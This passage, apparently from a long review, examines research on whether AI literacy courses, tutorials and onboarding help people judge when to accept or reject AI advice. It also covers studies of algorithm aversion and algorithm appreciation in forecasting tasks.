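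About a quarter of the pupils who attended the workshop (27) also missed the test. Clerc and colleagues attribute the absences to end-of-year scheduling. If the absent pupils were the least motivated, the remaining 76 would have looked better than the controls even without a workshop.

The result on follow-up questions is the least vulnerable to the 27 absences. Even if none of the absent pupils would have asked follow-up questions, the workshop group's rate would have been about 44%, well above the controls' 28%. If all of them would have accepted every underspecified prompt, the workshop group's acceptance rate would have been about 64%, almost the same as the controls'. The gain in final scores would disappear if the absent pupils had averaged about 7 out of 20. However, the follow-up result covers only pupils who had accepted an underspecified prompt, and the workshop itself influenced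 who did.

### Why self-rated literacy is a poor guide to behaviour

Many courses would look successful if their organisers only asked participants how much they had learned. In Estonia, the taught students rated their knowledge of how to use ChatGPT wisely at an average of 3.4 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.8 for the controls, but they rejected right answers almost twice as often as the controls did. In the French school, pupils' attitudes to AI and ratings of its usefulness were almost uncorrelated with their scores on the science problems (0.01).

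Self-ratings are also a poor guide to knowledge. Verí combined three studies in which people both rated their own AI literacy and took a test of it. The average correlation was 0.055, so self-ratings explained about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. All three studies come from one research programme and use versions of the same questionnaire, so the figure may not generalise. But Zhang and colleagues also found low correlations among 288 teachers, some of whom overestimated their knowledge while others underestimated it.

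One reason is that people need some knowledge of a subject to notice what they don't know about it. Another is that questionnaires often give higher scores for frequent use. In Zhang and colleagues' questionnaire, a teacher who asks a chatbot for help every day can truthfully agree that they are skilled in using AI for daily tasks, even if they never check its output. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) describes a similar problem with questions about what students achieve by using AI. The most deliberate and critical users scored lowest on these questions, because they let AI do less of their work.

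Working with AI can also make people overrate themselves. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 problems from an American law school admission test. They scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points. People with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately, and a second study with 452 people repeated the finding. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that most participants rarely sent more than one prompt per question. They had seldom tested the AI's answers, so they had little evidence for judging their own performance.

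Even people who notice that AI has influenced them may not know whether it helped. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI, then a case to diagnose before and after they consulted a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated its influence higher than the 94 students whose accuracy stayed the same. Because every student heard the lecture, the exercise can't show whether the lecture reduced the number who were misled.

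Some self-ratings do predict behaviour. In an experiment on choosing antidepressants by Jacobs and colleagues, cited by Puppart and Aru, clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times likelier to choose the treatment that an AI system recommended than those who called themselves "extremely familiar". But this does not show that they were likelier to follow wrong recommendations. Clinicians who know about machine learning may also differ from their colleagues in many other ways, so the result does not show that a course would change how often clinicians follow the AI.

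Knowledge tests are better than self-ratings but still measure behaviour only indirectly. Verí reports that 83 people's scores on a 20-question generative AI literacy test predicted their performance on AI-assisted tasks better than their self-ratings did. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), trainees on an AI course did better on quizzes after each unit but did not improve significantly on general AI literacy tests, so whether the course seemed to succeed could depend on the test used.

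### What might explain the mixed results

Longer lessons may work better, but practice could also explain the difference. The French workshop lasted two hours and included exercises, while the Estonian text took four minutes and included none. Adding interaction does not reliably help people learn facts. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), interactive simulations and static materials both improved people's knowledge of AI, and which worked better depended on the topic. To find out whether practice improves checking, researchers would have to compare lessons of equal length and similar content, with and without exercises.

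The French exercises also resembled the test, because pupils practised judging and revising prompts and could do the same in the test. They had learned to apply this habit to new subjects, which is useful, but the test did not require them to check a fact against an outside source. In the AutoCAMS experiments, practice with one kind of failure did little to help people with another, so a workshop on prompts may not help them spot an invented citation.

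Learners' ability to act on their doubts seems to matter at least as much as the lesson. The French pupils could ask another question, while the Estonian students had to accept an answer or solve a puzzle that many of them found too hard. Chen and colleagues' participants could notice contradictions but knew too little about the subjects to notice factual errors. AI literacy teaching is therefore more likely to succeed among people who know their subject and have the time and tools to check the AI's answers.

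What learners already know about AI may matter too. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on health questions, found that information about risks reduced trust in chatbots. People who scored higher on an AI literacy test became more confident in their decisions, while those who scored lower lost more trust and became no more confident. The added confidence may be misplaced, but the result suggests that information about risks can do little more than make beginners suspicious. Puppart and Aru recommend teaching which tasks AI does reliably as well as its weaknesses.

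Such lists also go out of date. The Estonian text taught students that ChatGPT may fail at simple maths and logic, which was accurate for GPT-4o in 2024. Current models solve much harder problems, so the same lesson would now encourage students to reject answers that are usually right. The habit of comparing an answer with its source stays useful for longer, but a general course can't teach people how often, or on which cases, the particular system they use fails.

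## Teaching where a particular system is strong and weak

A course on a particular system can teach people which cases that system gets wrong. Suppose software reads 100 forms, 80 of them typed and 20 handwritten. It reads 76 of the typed forms correctly but only four of the handwritten ones. A clerk working alone reads 70% of each kind correctly. The clerk would get 80 forms right by accepting every reading from the software and 70 by ignoring them all. The clerk would get 90 right by accepting the software's readings of the typed forms and reading the handwritten ones unaided.

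Without having to judge individual readings, this clerk accepts 76 of the 80 correct readings and only four of the 20 wrong ones, a discrimination (*d′*) of about 2.5.

The clerk also has to know their own error rate. If they could read only three of the handwritten forms, they would do better to accept the software's readings, four of which are right. In general, people do better to accept advice on a kind of case when the system errs on it less often than they do. This works only if the system's errors are systematic and occur in kinds of case that people can recognise in advance.

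### Telling people when to trust a tool

Aviation researchers proposed this kind of training in the 1990s. Marvin Cohen, Raja Parasuraman and Jared Freeman argued that users of a decision aid need a separate level of trust for each situation, not one level for the whole aid. If the designers know where the aid is weak, an instructor can tell the users.

In *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, Masalonis (2003) had air traffic controllers look for aircraft on conflicting paths in a simulation. They were helped by a tool that was very reliable except when certain aircraft left their flight plans, and Masalonis told one group about this weakness beforehand. These controllers trusted the tool less in the situations where it was weak, but overall they performed no better than the others. They reported more conflicts, both real and false, so the training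 seems to have made them more willing to raise an alarm but not more accurate. They also said more often that they accepted the tool's judgments without question, which was usually the right thing to do, so learning about one weakness had not made them suspicious of the whole tool.

A similar lesson helped people who were short of time. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, asked 16 volunteers at a US Federal Aviation Administration research centre to reroute simulated flights around storms. None had experience with this kind of work. In each scenario, they had four minutes to choose routes for five flights while also answering messages and watching for congestion elsewhere. In most scenarios, a tool recommended one or three of the six open routes. Its recommendations were good half of the time and left out the best route the other half.

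All the volunteers knew that the tool's quality varied. Eight of them also saw three slides explaining that one of its two algorithms worked well for eastbound flights and the other for westbound flights, and they kept a card with this rule. Both groups chose equally good routes when they had few other tasks, but the eight who knew the rule chose better routes when they had many (*p* = 0.010). Woroch and colleagues suggest that people with spare time can compare the routes themselves, so they gain little from knowing when to trust the tool.

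The volunteers' own reports fit this explanation. Those who knew the rule said they relied on the tool much more when it was reliable, while the others said they relied on it about equally in both cases. But each group had only eight people, and the overall difference in route scores was not significant (*p* = 0.089). Woroch and colleagues scored the routes but did not count how often people accepted good and bad recommendations, so the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance are unknown. The rule was also unusually easy to apply, because it covered a whole scenario and the volunteers could see which algorithm was running before they began, whereas good and bad cases at work usually arrive mixed together.

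### Tutorials built from examples

The designers of a machine-learning system often cannot write such a card, because they don't know in advance where the system will fail or even which patterns it uses. Researchers have therefore tried to teach people with examples of the system's decisions.

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) used a model that detects fake hotel reviews. Real guests wrote half of the 1,600 reviews, and paid writers who had never stayed at the hotels invented the rest. The model was right 86% of the time. One of its clues, which few people would think of themselves, was the word "Chicago". People who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of particular places.

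The researchers randomly assigned 480 online workers to one of five tutorials or to no tutorial. One tutorial listed guidelines, for example that genuine reviews contain more detail about the layout of a room. Three others each presented ten example reviews. Workers guessed whether each one was fake, then saw the right answer, the model's prediction and the ten words that had most influenced that prediction. The fifth combined guidelines with examples.

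The three sets of examples differed in how the researchers chose them. One set was random. An algorithm chose another to cover as many of the model's important words as possible. If *I<sub>j</sub>* is the importance of word *j* across all the reviews, the algorithm looks for the ten examples *S* with the highest coverage:

coverage(*S*) = sum of *I<sub>j</sub>* over every word *j* highlighted in at least one example in *S*

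For the remaining set, a word counted only if it appeared in two examples at least three places apart, because people remember things better when they see them again after a gap.

Each worker then judged 20 new reviews without help from the model. Every tutorial group averaged about 60% correct, slightly more than the untrained group, but only the guidelines and the random examples produced a significant gain. Careful selection of the examples made no measurable difference. Of the workers who took a tutorial, 74% called it useful, a better rating than the results justified.

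In a second experiment, another 480 workers all took the combined tutorial, and some then saw the model's verdicts while judging reviews. Accuracy rose to above 70%, still well below the model's own. If advice on a yes-or-no task is right 86% of the time, a person who scores 75% must have rejected correct advice in at least 11 of every 100 cases. These workers would have gained most from accepting more advice.

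The model happened to be right on all ten examples, so the tutorials could not have taught anyone which of its verdicts to reject. They taught people to imitate the model, and people who imitate it imperfectly have no good reason to overrule it.

### Choosing examples that teach when to defer

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) designed examples to teach people when to let an AI system decide. They assume that people start with some habit of relying on the system, then learn from examples by similarity. Under this assumption, someone who has seen the system fail on a question about football will distrust it on similar questions and follow the old habit on all others.

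An algorithm selects the examples from past cases with known answers. For each case, it calculates whether the person or the system is more likely to be right. It then picks the example, and the range of similar cases around it, that would prevent the most errors if the person learned the lesson perfectly. It adds more examples in the same way, each time counting only the errors that remain. If all the cases within each range call for the same decision, this procedure is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the improvement possible with the best set of the same size.

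Simulated learners who followed the assumptions exactly learned quickly. In an image-sorting task, four examples raised their accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%. Perfect decisions about whom to trust would have raised it to 97.9%.

Real people learned less in a study by Mozannar and colleagues, in which 150 online workers answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The questions covered 11 topics, such as music and football, and the simulated AI system was always right on some topics and always wrong on the rest. One group worked through nine examples. After answering each question, these workers saw the right answer, the system's answer, two contrasting examples and words typical of the topic, then wrote down a rule for themselves. A second group learned from examples chosen by an older method, without the contrasting examples or typical words. A third group had no lessons.

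In the test, the system was right on 7 of 15 questions. Workers could answer each question themselves or press a button to let the system answer it. The scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer. The last three rows are estimates from the published averages, which is possible because the system's wrong answers scored close to 0.

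| Measure | New lessons | Older lessons | No lessons, but saw the AI's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score when the AI answered | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Score when the worker answered | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Wrong AI answers used (over-reliance) | 51% | 44% | 39% |
| Right AI answers not used (under-reliance) | 40% | 53% | 39% |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

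The new lessons brought no overall gain over no lessons, and the workers who took them used more of the system's wrong answers. But this comparison was unfair to the new lessons, because untaught workers could read the system's answer before deciding whether to use it, while workers given either the new or the older lessons had to decide from the question alone. Untaught workers may also have used the system's answer mainly to save typing when it matched their own. The group with the older lessons is a better comparison, and workers who took the new lessons scored about five points higher than that group, though they were still poor at telling the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

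Only 25 of the 50 workers with the new lessons wrote down the right rules. Others wrote rules that were too broad, for example that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good only at questions about musicians. The 25 who got the rules right scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest. These two groups were not randomly assigned, so part of the gap may reflect more careful reading by those who got the rules right.

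Even these 25 scored only 53.4 when they let the system answer. If they had followed their own rules, they would have scored close to 100 on the topics they had studied. Forgetting can't explain the failure, because their notes stayed on the screen during the test. They may have misjudged which topic a question belonged to, or pressed the button because it was less work than finding the answer.

### Describing the system's weak areas in words

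Half of the learners had failed to work out the rules, so the next version supplied them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, wrote an algorithm that finds groups of cases where people rely badly on the AI system, then describes each group in plain language. People learn these descriptions in an onboarding session before they start using the system.

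In a small invented example of how the algorithm works, people look for traffic lights in 60 blurred photographs with help from an AI system. The table gives the number of right answers for each kind of photograph.

| Kind of photograph (20 of each) | People's present habits | Always use the AI | Always ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty highway at night | 13 | 18 | 12 |
| City street by day | 16 | 15 | 17 |
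| Junction in heavy rain | 12 | 9 | 16 |

1. The researchers collect the right answer for each photograph, the AI's answer, the answer people give alone, and a record of whether people use the AI when they have it.
2. A model converts each photograph into a list of numbers, so that photographs with similar descriptions lie close together.
3. The algorithm looks for the group and the rule that would add the most right answers to those people already get. Always using the AI on empty highways at night would add five.
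4. It keeps that rule and searches again. Always ignoring the AI at rainy junctions would add four. The best rule for city streets would add only one, so if the researchers require a gain of at least three, the search stops.

People who learn both rules and otherwise keep their habits get 50 photographs right, up from 41. They would get 42 right if they always used the AI and 45 if they always ignored it.

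The real algorithm forms unnamed groups by trying out centres and distances in the space of numbers, with limits on how large and how mixed a group may be. A language model then describes each group after reading captions of 15 photographs inside it and five outside. To improve the description, the algorithm finds the outside photograph that fits it best and the inside photograph that fits it worst, and the language model revises the description. In one case, the first description covered all highways at night and left out that the roads were empty, because captions mention cars only when there are some. Two more rounds corrected this.

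The algorithm's groups may still not match the system's real weaknesses. Mozannar and colleagues tested this by simulating people and AI systems with known strengths and weaknesses. The groups scored 0.02 for the road photographs, 0.07 for another set of images and 0.17 for exam questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A group can be useful without matching exactly, but scores this low are a reason to check every description before teaching it.

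In the onboarding session, people answer an example from each group and learn whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description, the rule, more examples and how well people and the AI do on that group. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong. The researchers tested the session on blurred road photographs, with 50 online participants in each study condition, and on multiple-choice exam questions with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022.

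| Measure | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Accuracy with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Pressed the "use AI" button, no lessons | 16.5% | 40.0% |
| Pressed the "use AI" button, after lessons | 25.5% | 40.6% |

On the traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 9). The trained group also did better than either people or the AI alone. Accepting more of the AI's advice can't explain this, because accepting all of it would have given only 79% accuracy. Trained people either knew better when to use the AI or had become better at spotting traffic lights from the feedback on the examples. Testing some trained people without the AI would have separated these explanations,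 but the researchers didn't do this. They recorded how often people pressed the button but not how often the AI was right when they did, so over-reliance and under-reliance are unknown here too.

It is also unclear whether the written rules helped. Another group received no rules but practised with feedback on examples chosen by an older algorithm, and scored 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues point out that this was not significantly better than no lessons, but it was not significantly worse than the full lessons either. Practice with feedback may account for much of the gain.

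On the exam questions, the lessons had no measurable effect, although the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about four points. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's answers often contained signs of uncertainty, such as a statement that the question lacked necessary information, so people could already see which answers were doubtful and had less to gain from a lesson.

Everyone, including the untrained groups, had read a card with the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on certain kinds of case, which makes any benefit of the lessons harder to detect. For the traffic lights, the card put the AI's accuracy at 86% for photographs with no traffic lights and 62% for those with one to four. Nobody could use these figures to decide whether to trust the AI, because a person who knew how many traffic lights a photograph contained would not need its advice. The card's figures for daytime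 photographs and scenes without cars were more useful, because people can see these features at once.

### Correcting people's view of their own skill

People who know a system's weaknesses can still reject good advice because they overrate themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* tested a tutorial meant to correct this. In the experiment, 249 online participants answered difficult logic questions, first alone and then with advice that was right two thirds of the time. Between two sets of six questions, everyone answered four more. About half then saw the right answers to these four, with an explanation of why their own choice had been wrong. The others got no feedback.

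The tutorial made people better at judging their own scores. Among the 87 people who took it after misjudging their score on the first set, the average misjudgment fell from 1.7 questions to 1.1. But people who took the tutorial did not use the advice measurably better on the second set than people who had not taken it.

The researchers then looked separately at people who had overestimated themselves and people who had underestimated themselves. The table shows the two ratios for cases where people disagreed with the AI. RAIR measures how often they adopted its advice when it was right, and RSR measures how often they resisted its advice when it was wrong.

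| People who took the tutorial | Accuracy, before and after | RAIR, before and after | RSR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had overestimated themselves (50) | 46%, 51% | 0.24, 0.36 | 0.29, 0.52 |
| Had underestimated themselves (37) | 73%, 55% | 0.68, 0.45 | 0.72, 0.30 |

The researchers conclude that the tutorial helped people who had overrated themselves and harmed people who had underrated themselves, though none of the gains passed their strict test of significance. They suggest that seeing the AI's mistakes may have given the second group an illusion of superiority.

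Luck could explain the changes more simply. Someone who scores unusually badly on six questions is likely to have overestimated their score, and someone who scores unusually well is likely to have underestimated it. On the next six questions, both groups' scores tend to move towards the average, with or without a tutorial. Both groups did move towards the average accuracy of 57%. To show that the tutorial caused the changes, the researchers would have had to compare these people with others who had misjudged themselves in the same way but had no tutorial. They report only a comparison between the same people's first and second sets.

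The tutorial also taught people only how good they were at logic questions overall. This could help them decide how readily to accept advice, but the clerk needs to know which kinds of form they read better than the software does. The lessons about traffic lights came closer to teaching this, because they compared people with the AI separately for each group of photographs.

### When the system or the cases change

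Lessons about a particular system can become wrong as soon as its developer updates it. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on Wikipedia questions that people's understanding of a system has to change whenever the system does. Suppose an update raises the AI's score at rainy junctions from nine out of 20 photographs to 19. People who have learned to ignore it there will still get 16 right, three fewer than if they accepted its answers. An update that lowers its score on empty highways from 18 to ten would be worse, because people have learned to trust it there and may have stopped looking for themselves.

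Even if the system stays the same, people may meet cases their lessons did not cover. The workers who answered Wikipedia questions had lessons on only nine of the 11 topics. When they let the system answer, they scored 51.4 on the topics they had studied and 43.0 on the two they had not. There were few questions on those two topics, so the difference may be due to chance. None of these experiments updated the system after the lessons, so it is unknown how long people would keep following a rule after an update made it wrong.

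One remedy is to produce new lessons automatically after each update, by running the new system on the same past cases and searching again for its weak areas. The answers people gave without the system can be reused, because the update did not change people's skill. But staff then have to unlearn the old rules, and an employer who uses a chatbot over the internet may not know when the provider has changed the model.

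Developers can also make updates less disruptive by training a new version to avoid errors the old one did not make, as Gagan Bansal and colleagues proposed in 2019. They measure compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version was right in 90 of 100 cases and the new one is right in 93, but the new one fails in six that the old one got right. Compatibility is then 84/90, or 93%. The update is more accurate overall, but it makes six new errors where users had reason to trust the system.

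Some lessons are more likely to stay accurate after a system is updated because they don't list particular weaknesses. Chiang and Yin's warning about unfamiliar cases is one example, though it is less precise.

It is harder to teach people where large language models are strong and weak than to do the same for a traffic-light detector, because the models handle almost any task and their errors don't follow human ideas of difficulty. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, note that people who see a model write poems and answer intricate questions assume it can also do simple arithmetic. People who generalise like this from hard tasks to seemingly easier ones will trust the model on tasks it gets wrong. The arithmetic example may no longer apply to the leading models.

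Earlier attempts to teach people where language models fail had not fully succeeded, and Stringham and colleagues investigated why. One possible reason is that automatic methods for finding the models' weak areas gave mixed results. Another is how the teaching was measured. In their user study, the lessons improved scores on a new measure of whether the teaching had worked, but not the accuracy of people and model together, which an employer would also need to improve. They conclude that the approach could still work with better methods for finding errors and better measures.

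An office that uses a language model for one narrow job has an easier task, because it can test the model on its own past cases and ignore everything else the model can do. It still needs many cases of each kind. If the model makes errors on three of 20 leases, its true error rate on leases could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The office might need to check a few hundred leases to know whether to warn its staff about the model's work on them, and the provider may replace the model before the office has finished.

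## Training people to use algorithms they would otherwise reject

People benefit from knowing where a system is strong only if they are willing to use it there. In the ten datasets that Berger, Analytis and colleagues reanalysed, people who had disagreed with a correct AI system adopted its answer only about a third of the time. Researchers have tried to reduce such rejections by showing people an algorithm's record, explaining how it works, demonstrating that it improves and giving them more practice. Much of this work builds on five experiments about forecasting.

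### The experiments that named algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as a business school's admissions officer. Participants received eight facts about each real student, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how well the student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes from the same facts.

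Researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true results. A third made forecasts and saw the model's as well, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The choice applied to all ten students.

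People who had seen the model forecast were much less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues' test statistics imply that the share choosing the model was up to 41 percentage points lower among people who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own than among people who had not seen the model's. People who had seen their own errors were not significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

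The other studies varied the task, the pay and the human forecaster. In studies 3a and 3b, online workers ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. In study 4, people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, and were still less likely to choose the model after seeing it err, so attachment to one's own opinion does not fully explain the effect.

| Study | People | Average error: model | Average error: human | Average bonus: model | Average bonus: human |
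|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students | 361 | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | $1.78 | $1.38 |
| 2: students | 206 | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles | $1.77 | $1.09 |
| 3a: airline passengers | 410 | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks | $0.48 | $0.31 |
| 3b: airline passengers | 1,036 | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks | $0.49 | $0.30 |
| 4: students, another person's forecasts | 354 | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | $1.79 | $1.38 |

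Choosing the human over the algorithm cost people an average of 22% of their bonus in the first study and more than a third in the airline studies.

Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the effect to a loss of confidence in the model. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.04 in the first study's control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. People's confidence in their own forecasts hardly varied with what they had seen. Most people who were equally confident in both still chose the human forecasts. In the second study, people whose pay depended on an easier target were more confident in themselves and chose the model less often, which suggests that people resist models more on tasks that feel easy.

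The all-or-nothing choice may exaggerate algorithm aversion. In *Not So Averse After All*, Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz replaced this kind of measure because it requires people to give up their own judgment. Someone who refuses to hand over all ten forecasts might still be willing to average their forecast with the model's, which is often sensible.

### People who prefer algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found instead that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included guessing someone's weight and forecasting the popularity of songs. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. The researchers also found that professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made the professionals less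 accurate.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. In the control group of Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, people were also more confident in the model than in themselves. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) tested both situations in one experiment, in which 452 people made forecasts with advice from a person or an algorithm. They relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers whose performance they had not seen, but relied less on the algorithm once they had seen it make mistakes.

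Some apparent algorithm aversion may also be reluctance to take any advice. Tse and colleagues (2024) report that Logg and colleagues raised this objection to earlier experiments, since people usually give their own judgment more weight than anyone else's. Teaching people about algorithms would not remove that reluctance. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not seem to need a personal approach. Training that shows an algorithm is accurate may therefore not persuade people who want personal treatment.

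Trainers need to know how experienced their trainees are. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, while novices were more likely to be misled by wrong advice.

### Showing people both records

Showing people who underrate an algorithm its record beside their own can make them less likely to use it. Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies in which some participants saw both a model's forecasts and a human's, and 610 of these 741 participants saw the model make smaller errors on average. In the four studies with a comparison group, even the participants who saw the model do better chose it less often than people who had never seen it forecast, although the difference was not significant in study 3a (*p* = 0.11).

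One reason may be that 15 forecasts are too few to show a modest advantage. In the first study, only 61 of the 90 people who saw both records saw the model do better. The other 29 had no evidence from their own practice for preferring it. The model's average error during practice was 3.5 percentiles smaller than the human's, with a standard deviation of 6.1 across participants. If all that variation was luck, people would need about 120 forecasts for 95% of them to see the model do better.

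The airline studies support this explanation. The model's errors were about half as large as people's, and 91% of those who saw both records saw the model do better. The drop in the share choosing the model was smaller, at most 13 percentage points in study 3a and 16 in study 3b. The model's clear advantage therefore reduced the drop but did not turn it into an increase.

A trainer could instead present a summary of several hundred past cases, with the average error of the model and of people like the learner. Gao, Wang and Wang (2022) registered a related experiment, *Expertise, Personal Experience, and Algorithm Aversion (study 4)*. They planned to tell about 262 doctors how their own performance compared with an AI system's, then measure how often the doctors switched to its diagnosis. The registry marks the experiment as completed but lists no results.

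### Explaining how a model works

*Sensitivity to interventions and the relationship with numeracy* (Dzieżyk, Hetmańczuk and Traczyk, 2020), published in the Polish journal *Decyzje*, compared feedback with an explanation. In two studies, participants estimated how 46 real 15-year-olds had scored on a maths test. They could compare their estimates with those of a statistical model that used five facts about each pupil, including whether the pupil had repeated a year and how often they played online games. The model was more accurate than the participants, but they tended not to rely on it.

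In the second study, some participants received feedback on the model's predictions and others read a detailed description of the model. Reading the description led to better estimates. This is one of the more encouraging results for training because it concerns the quality of people's answers, not just their willingness to use the model.

The explanation may not have reduced algorithm aversion. Dzieżyk and colleagues conclude that people kept avoiding the model even though it outperformed them. Describing a model also teaches people about the task, so someone who learns that repeating a year matters more than online games can make better estimates alone. Lai and colleagues' tutorials similarly helped people spot fake hotel reviews without the AI.

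### Demonstrating that an algorithm learns

People may forgive a colleague's mistake because they expect the colleague to learn from it. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, argue that people reject algorithms after an error because they assume that algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes. In seven preregistered studies, they tested this explanation and ways of correcting the assumption, such as showing performance figures that improved over time and giving the algorithm a name that implied learning. Both methods increased trust in algorithms or willingness to choose them, including in studies where the choice affected participants' pay.

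Reich and colleagues told people about an algorithm's improvement, while Berger, Adam and colleagues let people experience it. In the second study, participants imagined working at a call centre and forecast the number of incoming calls. They relied less on an algorithm after seeing it err without improving, but not when it improved from one trial to the next.

In five experiments with 1,167 participants, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people also used algorithms with a "learning" label more than unlabelled ones. The algorithms gave financial or health advice, and participants' decisions affected their pay.

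Whether people should respond to such demonstrations depends on the system. If a model's error has fallen steadily from 30 calls to ten, its next error will probably be nearer ten than the average of 20, so relying on it more is reasonable. But Berger, Adam and colleagues distinguish systems that keep learning in use from those that stop learning once released. The second kind will repeat its mistakes until someone updates it. Teaching staff that such a system learns from its errors would give them a false reason to trust it, and they might stop reporting errors they expect it to correct itself.

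A label is particularly risky because it contains no information about accuracy. Figures that show improvement at least let people see how large the errors still are, and a trainer can take them from the system's real record.

### Repeated use and statistical education

Aversion may also fade as people keep using an algorithm. Leffrang (2025), in *Imperfections of Machine Learning*, cites an experiment by Turel and Kalhan in which people were at first averse to algorithmic advice on estimating weights but became less averse after using it. In an experiment where 87 people made a series of forecasts, Leffrang did not find aversion immediately after bad advice, and the estimates suggested that people relied on the algorithm more over time. Trust in the spacecraft simulation's diagnostic aid also recovered with use.

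These results differ from those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants practised for ten or 15 rounds and then made a single choice. An employer who judges a new tool by its use in the first week may therefore pay for training when use would have risen without it. But people can get used to a poor tool as well as a good one, so rising use over several weeks does not prove that they have learned when the tool is right.

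Trainers can disclose an algorithm's faults and still win acceptance for it. Leffrang ran ten online experiments with 1,428 participants in total. In several, participants learned about imperfections such as missing information or uncertainty in forecasts, and Leffrang concludes that imperfections can sometimes reduce aversion. Someone who expects a model to be off by 20 percentiles on average has less reason to abandon it when it makes an error of that size.

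General education in statistics has less predictable effects. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,921 people in 20 countries about situations in which an algorithm made a decision. People with higher statistical literacy trusted algorithms less when the stakes were high, but more when the stakes were low and the algorithm was of a familiar kind. How explainable the algorithm was had no apparent effect on trust.

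These correlations cannot show what effect a statistics course would have, but they count against the idea that people reject algorithms because they don't understand numbers. Dzieżyk and colleagues likewise found that people with higher statistical numeracy were more reluctant to use the model, even though it outperformed them. Leffrang found a non-linear relationship between AI literacy and aversion, in which more literacy did not consistently go with more or less acceptance. The short text about ChatGPT in Estonia led people to reject more correct answers.

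Greater distrust of algorithms in high-stakes cases may be good judgment. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues interpret it as a sign that statistically literate people evaluate algorithms critically before making important decisions. But they measured trust in imagined situations with no right or wrong advice, so people who would reject an excellent medical algorithm could have given the same answers.

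### Training in the task itself

Another kind of training improves people's skill at the task without teaching them about the algorithm. *Training and AI Aversion*, a talk at the business school of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reported an experiment in which people trained in a prediction task were slightly more accepting of AI advice than a control group with equal experience of the task. Such training might have been expected to increase aversion, since professionals seem to resist algorithms more than lay people do. The trained people also reacted more strongly to the AI's performance on a single occasion, giving its advice less weight after it did worse than they had and more weight after it did better.

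The talk's abstract gives no effect sizes. It closely matches the abstract for *Expertise, Personal Experience and Algorithm Aversion* (Gao, Wang and Wang, 2021) in the American Economic Association's registry of experiments, so the two probably describe the same project. The registry lists no published paper.

In the registered design, 1,200 people practise a prediction task ten times. The "experts" get feedback on their performance immediately, and the "laypeople" get it later. The comparison is good because both groups spend the same time on the task and differ only in whether they can learn from each attempt. The experimenters then tell participants that the AI did better or worse than them and measure how much weight participants give its next piece of advice. According to Gao and colleagues' original registration, six-point differences had little effect in a pilot, so the main experiment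 used differences of 12 and 24 points.

If this is the experiment behind the talk, its "experts" had only ten rounds of feedback, far less training than a radiologist. In that case, the result suggests that a little skill at a task does not by itself make people reject AI advice. Professionals may resist it for reasons that such brief training would not create, such as years of being the authority or fear of losing their jobs.

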